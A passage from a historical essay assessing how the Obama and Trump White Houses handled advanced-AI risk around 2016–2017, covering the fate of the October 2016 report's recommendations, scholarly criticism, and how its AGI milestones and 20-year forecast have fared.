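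Obama, too, had told his security officials to worry mainly about hostile people with better tools. But the 2017 national security strategy left out his precaution of watching for general AI. The omission of a distant risk is not surprising in a document that covers the whole world in a few dozen pages, but no other White House policy document from 2017 appears to have discussed the subject.

### What became of five recommendations

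Recommendation 10 was for the AI subcommittee to monitor milestones, revise its list of them and report regularly to senior officials. The subcommittee existed later, since the White House's AI website describes it as the working arm of a more senior committee. Either it survived the change of president or officials revived it, so this does not show that it met in 2017. It does not appear to have published a revised list of milestones by the end of that year, and the website's account of federal AI research does not mention one.

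The subcommittee was only asked to consider reporting to the public, so it could have reported to senior officials in private. But the OSTP director and the president's assistant for science and technology would naturally have received a report, and both posts were vacant. A report passed up through the National Science and Technology Council would have reached Wackler, who was filling in for both. The vacancies give reason to doubt that the reports continued, but they don't prove that the reports stopped, because the subcommittee's agency members could still have informed their own superiors and the National Security Council was still operating.

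Recommendation 11, to monitor AI progress in other countries, is harder to judge because much of the monitoring would have been secret. The National Security Strategy shows that officials were paying attention to rivals' use of AI, but that is different from watching for signs that another country was approaching general AI. An analyst following China's surveillance systems could easily miss a laboratory result that made one program better at many kinds of work.

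Recommendation 12 called for companies to report their progress, but the government does not appear to have set up a regular way for them to do so by the end of 2017. Officials did have access to the companies. In June 2017, for example, Trump sat between the chief executives of Apple and Microsoft at a White House roundtable, but the council that hosted it existed to modernise the government's own technology. A company could also have briefed officials without either side announcing it.

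The other two recommendations were about diplomacy. Recommendation 20 called for a government-wide strategy on international engagement over AI, with a list of topics that needed attention. The White House does not appear to have published one in 2017. This is the recommendation that officials are most likely to have dropped, because a strategy has to be written down and shared with the agencies that are supposed to follow it. However, a draft may have circulated inside the government.

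There was some activity on Recommendation 21, which was to deepen cooperation with other countries, companies and researchers. American officials met their G7 counterparts in Turin in September 2017, where ministers adopted a declaration with an annex on AI, and attended the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November. Both meetings would probably have taken place without the October report. The report set no standard for deeper cooperation, so officials could claim to have followed the recommendation by doing what they would have done anyway.

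The Trump White House does not appear to have formally withdrawn any of the five recommendations, and it did not need to, since they were only advice. It is therefore hard to tell from outside which ones officials abandoned and which they followed quietly. The companion research plan is easier to trace, because in August 2018 the administration told officials to update it and then asked for public comments.

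By then the White House had changed how it coordinated AI policy. On 10 May 2018 it announced the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of senior research officials that included Jason Matheny, according to AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust*. The AI subcommittee came under the new committee's direction.

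## How historians, scholars and participants judge the engagement

No professional historian appears to have published a full study of how the executive branch dealt with advanced AI risk before 2018. The events are only about ten years old, and many of the records are still closed. The existing judgements come from policy scholars, former officials and advocates, and most are about AI policy in general. A scholar who found the October 2016 report weak on strategy may have had no opinion on superintelligence, so that criticism is only indirect evidence of how well officials handled the risk.

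### Lasting foundations

Lynne Parker, who co-led the work on the 2016 research plan, thought the government had since made substantial progress, including good progress under all seven of the plan's strategies, one of which covered safety and security. As she left the White House in 2022, she told Federal News Network that agencies were "acting on these reports" and had built up their capacity to use AI. By then, the government's AI website listed more than 20 agency strategy documents, and a network of federally backed AI research institutes had received $360 million.

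Her best evidence is that the 2016 plan continued under the next president. *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter of the critical book *At the Speed of Irrelevance*, counts seven of the eight strategies in the Trump administration's updated plan as continuations of the 2016 ones and concludes that the Trump plan was essentially Obama's.

The chapter also accuses OSTP of hiding Obama's work on AI from Trump so that Trump could claim to be first. It quotes a 2020 OSTP report that called Trump the first president to name AI as a research priority. The quote shows that officials flattered the president, but not that they hid anything from him. The administration had openly presented its 2019 plan as an update of the 2016 plan.

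Parker was judging her own work. Most of what she listed would help more people build and use AI, such as computing power for researchers and staff with AI skills for agencies. She also mentioned agencies thinking about how to use AI without causing harm, but the control problem does not come up in the interview.

In the podcast interview *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Thomas Kalil, who chaired the committee that approved the October report, explained why a topic in a plan may never become a programme. He was discussing how someone might get agencies to fund more research on existential risk, including AI safety. DARPA, he said, ends each project after about four years, which frees roughly a quarter of its $3.5 billion budget for new projects each year. Programme managers propose those projects, and the director does not necessarily choose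 them. Anyone who wants DARPA to take up a subject must therefore find an outstanding scientist with a good idea who can defend it against the agency's standard list of questions and is willing to spend four years in Washington.

The National Science Foundation usually needs extra money before it takes on a new field, because it will not stop funding an existing one, such as physics, to make room.

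By Kalil's account, the research plan did only the easier part of the job, because DARPA would still need a scientist and the National Science Foundation would still need money. The claim that the engagement laid lasting foundations is therefore much stronger for federal AI research in general than for advanced AI risk.

### Acknowledged and set aside

A harsher judgement is that the White House acknowledged the risk from advanced AI and then set it aside. The best evidence is the October report, in which the committee assessed the risk in five paragraphs and did not mention it in any of the 23 recommendations.

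Policy scholars made a broader version of the complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the White House report with reports from committees of the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons. They found that all three adequately addressed various ethical, social and economic topics but lacked an overall political vision and long-term strategy. They wrote that "we need a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics". Their long-term concern was mainly what kind of society AI should serve and who should decide, rather than whether people could control a superintelligence.

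Cath and colleagues called the research plan detailed, but only an outline of interesting goals. In early 2017, they saw little sign that the Trump administration had the interest or staff to carry out the recommendations, and thought the plan "may remain only aspirational". Terah Lyons, a participant, had similar doubts about the December report on jobs, according to Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017). Their doubts proved right that year, when OSTP lost most of its technology staff.

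The European Parliament's committee made bolder proposals for institutions. It wanted a European agency for robotics and AI, staffed by regulators and outside experts, that would monitor trends and report every year. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a register of smart robots. A permanent agency could have kept watching for milestones when the government changed, which the AI subcommittee was badly placed to do. But the committee focused on robots and largely left out AI systems without bodies, so its proposals would not have covered AlphaGo. It was also only asking the European Commission to act.

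*Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same scholars, compares the aims of later European and American strategies with what each had achieved. On the American side, it mostly covers the policies of the Trump and Biden administrations.

Defenders of the White House can reply that officials did more than mention the danger. The research plan named four topics related to the control problem, and Obama recommended watching for signs of general AI. Lyons said in a 2018 podcast that Obama took a personal interest in the work on AI (EY, 2018). The research plan is a real but small exception to the charge. Obama's interest is weaker evidence, because he was interested in many parts of AI.

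Dean Ball has offered a more general defence of waiting. According to 80,000 Hours, he spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he argued that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". In his view, the people are supposed to want something first, and the government then responds.

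By that standard, officials in 2016 had little reason to do more, since there was no public demand for action on superintelligence. The approach works well when early failures are visible and recoverable, as when a car crash leads to an investigation and perhaps a new rule, but a system of the kind Bostrom feared might give no such warning.

Where regulation is concerned, Ball's position also supports the committee's same-policies argument. He thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely in less than 20 years but opposes regulating AI now, so people who disagree completely about the date can still want the same rules.

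### Present harms first

Supporters of the White House's priorities argue that officials were right to deal with existing harms first. In 2016 officials knew of a death in a car using Autopilot, and of software that wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend. Their evidence that an AI system might resist correction consisted of arguments and toy examples.

Ed Felten, who led the AI work at OSTP, kept to these priorities after he left office. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, he talked about biased algorithms and about workers whose skills would not match the available jobs. He said governments had spent a long time learning to hold human officials accountable, through transparency, anti-corruption laws and due process rules, but had no equivalent for algorithms. He added that the alternative to an AI system is a decision by people, who are also biased and often cannot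 explain themselves. He did not mention general AI, but the published interview is short and includes no question about it, so the omission is weak evidence of his views.

More recently, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large AI companies, warned in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of general AI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities, similarly argues in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that stories about superintelligence serve deliberate political purposes, and that politicians in several countries now concentrate on speculative future systems. One of his examples is the British taskforce on frontier AI, whose remit centred on extreme risks.

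This criticism fits the 2020s better than 2016. About 450 words on general AI in a 39-page report can hardly have crowded out work on bias. The White House did leave many questions about present harms unanswered, as Cath and colleagues pointed out, but superintelligence was not the reason for any of these gaps. The council relied on transparency to make AI fair without recommending how to achieve that transparency. It asked for unbiased data without suggesting who would have the authority to declare it unbiased. It also wanted ethics training for engineers, which Cath and colleagues feared might let the government pass its responsibilities to companies and citizens.

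Putting present harms first was reasonable on the evidence available in 2016, but it did not settle how much attention the less urgent problem of advanced AI deserved. In September 2016, Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts of human-level AI for Open Philanthropy, a foundation investigating the risks of advanced AI. He asked, among other things, whether the field's history of hype should make people discount new forecasts. The council was considering much the same history at the time, but used it mainly to cast doubt on predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon, while the foundation used it to help decide what to do about the risks. The evidence was compatible with either use, or both.

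### Promotion and reassurance

Some critics think the White House cared more about promoting AI and calming the public than about managing risk. There is good evidence for the point about promotion, some of it from participants. Lyons told Federal News Network that a "significant portion" of the work on the October report concerned how the United States could remain a leading technological power. Jason Furman's biggest worry about AI had been that there was too little of it.

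Cath and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the text. They identified innovation as the unifying theme of the White House's approach. In their reading, officials believed that AI was good for innovation and growth, and that growth was good for society. They thought the report's confident tone resembled Silicon Valley's and that officials relied on free-market ideas without saying so. They criticised the plan to fit AI into existing regulations, comparing it to putting "new round pegs into old square holes".

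They thought self-regulation was useful but too limited, because it would tend to favour the companies' goals. Their example was the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies launched in September 2016. Lyons became its executive director after leaving government. Her move shows how close the officials who wrote about AI risk were to the industry, though there was nothing improper about it.

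The National Science and Technology Council relied on the "private-sector expert community" for its forecast that general AI was at least decades away, which raises a similar problem. Company researchers knew the technology best, but they also had reasons to play down superintelligence. Fear of it might bring regulation, and excitement about it might lead to disappointment and funding cuts, as had happened to AI research before. Their scepticism may have been sincere, and even correct, but officials assessing a risk should also have some evidence from people with no commercial interest in the technology.

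Defenders of the White House can answer that OSTP exists partly to promote science, so its staff would be expected to care about American leadership. Promoting AI can also give the government a reason to make it reliable, since a hospital, for example, will not buy a diagnostic program it cannot trust. But that reasoning applies to accidents in products on sale, and gives officials little reason to fund work on dangers that customers have not encountered.

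The evidence that officials wanted to reassure the public is weaker. Hibbard, an advocate of public control over AI, suspected them of understating its impact to avoid alarm, but he offered no evidence of their motives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council said in Pittsburgh that he worried about a public backlash, but he was only one speaker. The published report also included the survey that pointed to 2040, the finding that most respondents expected general AI to surpass people eventually, and the fear of human extinction, all of which officials could have left out if they only wanted to reassure the public.

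### The milestones after ten years

The council's three milestones are easier to assess than its motives.

The council's example of transfer learning was a program that could move quickly from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French or writing Russian poetry. This probably seemed a long way off, since the council noted that automatic translation had become usable only in the previous several years.

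A version of the first half appeared in November 2016, a month after the report, when Google researchers described a program trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English. It could also translate between Japanese and Korean, a pair it had never seen in training. Today a single large language model, trained mainly to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, can translate Chinese into French and write a poem in Russian within a minute.

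Language models have clearly achieved the council's goal, which it defined as an algorithm whose results people could apply to a wide range of new tasks. They do not strictly satisfy the example, because they had already been trained on Chinese, French and a great deal of Russian poetry and so are not transferring what they learned from Spanish.

The council thought another milestone would be a single method for applications that had previously needed several. In June 2017, within the period officials were supposed to be monitoring, Google researchers published the transformer, a new neural network design they had built for translation. Other researchers later used it for writing, computer code, speech, images and the control of robots, which had mostly needed their own methods. The milestone has largely been met, though engineers still combine transformers with other tools, such as search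 engines.

For broader, less structured tasks, the example was a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. No robot appears to have reached that standard. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and said its staff could steer it remotely through chores it had not learned.

Language models now fit the council's description of the milestone, though not its example of a robot. The council described a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, and language models now summarise contracts, write software and answer questions about medicine. An official who watched only for the robot would therefore have missed most of the progress.

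Two of the three milestones have largely been met, and the third has been met in software but not in the home. People still disagree about how close this brings general AI. Researchers who expected it to come from transfer learning can say that it is near, while those who expected it to come through robots can say that it is not.

### The 20-year forecast

The covering letter's forecast that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years runs until October 2036. It is only halfway through, and current opinions differ widely on whether it will hold for the second half.

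Some forecasts have advanced AI arriving very soon. In March 2025, OSTP was again collecting public comments, this time for the plan that Ball helped write. One response came from Anthropic, an AI company led by Dario Amodei, who had told the Pittsburgh workshop that it was too early to work directly on the long-term concerns. Anthropic now expected systems with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It was also selling AI, so it had reasons to expect a lot from it. Ball's forecast of superintelligence in under 20 years is slower, and would allow for it to arrive after 2036.

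Other experts are much more cautious. In a survey that the AAAI published the same month, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This doesn't show when they expected general AI, but it suggests that many researchers thought the field would need new ideas first.

A larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, found that forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50 percent point moved to 2116. The two questions should have had similar answers, so neither date deserves much trust.

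As a rough check on the letter, a straight line between the two points in the first set of answers puts the chance at about 28 percent by 2036, for a standard that is if anything harder to meet than the council's. The letter looks much more likely to be right on the second set of answers.

People may still disagree in 2036 about whether the forecast was right, because the council defined general AI without proposing a test for it. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen called one of OpenAI's models AGI, and many researchers rejected the description.

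### Reasonable in 2016 and right since

Whether a forecast comes true does not prove whether the forecaster reasoned well. It is reasonable to predict that a die will not land on six, even if it then does.

| What officials thought in October 2016 | Was it reasonable then? | Has it proved right? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines would match or beat people at more and more tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Competition might make companies more secretive | Yes | Yes. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the size and training data of GPT-4, partly because of competition |
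| Expanding narrow AI was a poor route to general AI | Yes, after decades of little headway | Doubtful |
| General AI was at least decades away | Yes, as a best guess | Not known before 2036 |
| General AI within 20 years was "very unlikely" | Too confident, given the survey the council cited | Not known before 2036, but harder to defend than in 2016 |

The third judgement may have aged worst. The council called it "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine solve one task and imagine machines with much broader abilities. Predicting the next word is a very narrow task, yet systems trained mainly to do it turned out to be able to do many others. Almost nobody could have known this in 2016, before the transformer existed, so it is hardly a reason to blame the council. But it weakens an important premise of the "at least decades" estimate, whatever happens by 2036.

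The letter's error was different because officials had the evidence against it at the time. The letter will turn out to be right if no general AI exists in October 2036, but "very unlikely" was still too strong given what its signatories knew.

The advice that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy is the hardest to judge, because nobody can know how the decade would have gone with a larger research budget. The advice will probably look sensible if general AI arrives late. If general AI arrives soon and nobody has solved the control problem, the government will seem to have missed an inexpensive opportunity in the years after 2016.

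### What the archives could change

Most of these judgements rest on published documents and a few interviews. The public has been able to request records from Obama's White House since January 2022, but the law allows the government to withhold confidential advice to the president until January 2029. Records from Trump's first term opened to requests in January 2026, and the same restriction can apply to them until 2033. Secret records of the defence and intelligence agencies may stay closed much longer.

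Drafts of the October report would be especially useful. They might show who wrote that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified, and whether anyone had listed the policies for each case, as the claim implies. Hibbard's suspicion would be much more plausible if officials removed a stronger warning because it might frighten people. If no such warning ever existed, officials probably did not take the danger seriously enough to hide it.

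The AI subcommittee's minutes from 2017 could show whether it kept monitoring milestones after the change of president. Evidence of regular private briefings would weaken the charge that the government set the risk aside. Correspondence about the research plan might show whether Jason Matheny or someone else proposed the passage on value alignment, and whether the task force considered asking for money. Agency grant files could list safety research that nobody described as such.

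Interviews will help historians understand motives, which official papers often leave out. Obama Presidency Oral History's *Story from the interview with Arun Majumdar* lists an interview with Kalil, who could explain what his committee thought it was approving. But participants now know about language models, and may remember being more worried or far-sighted in 2016 than they were. Historians will need drafts and emails from the time to check their accounts.
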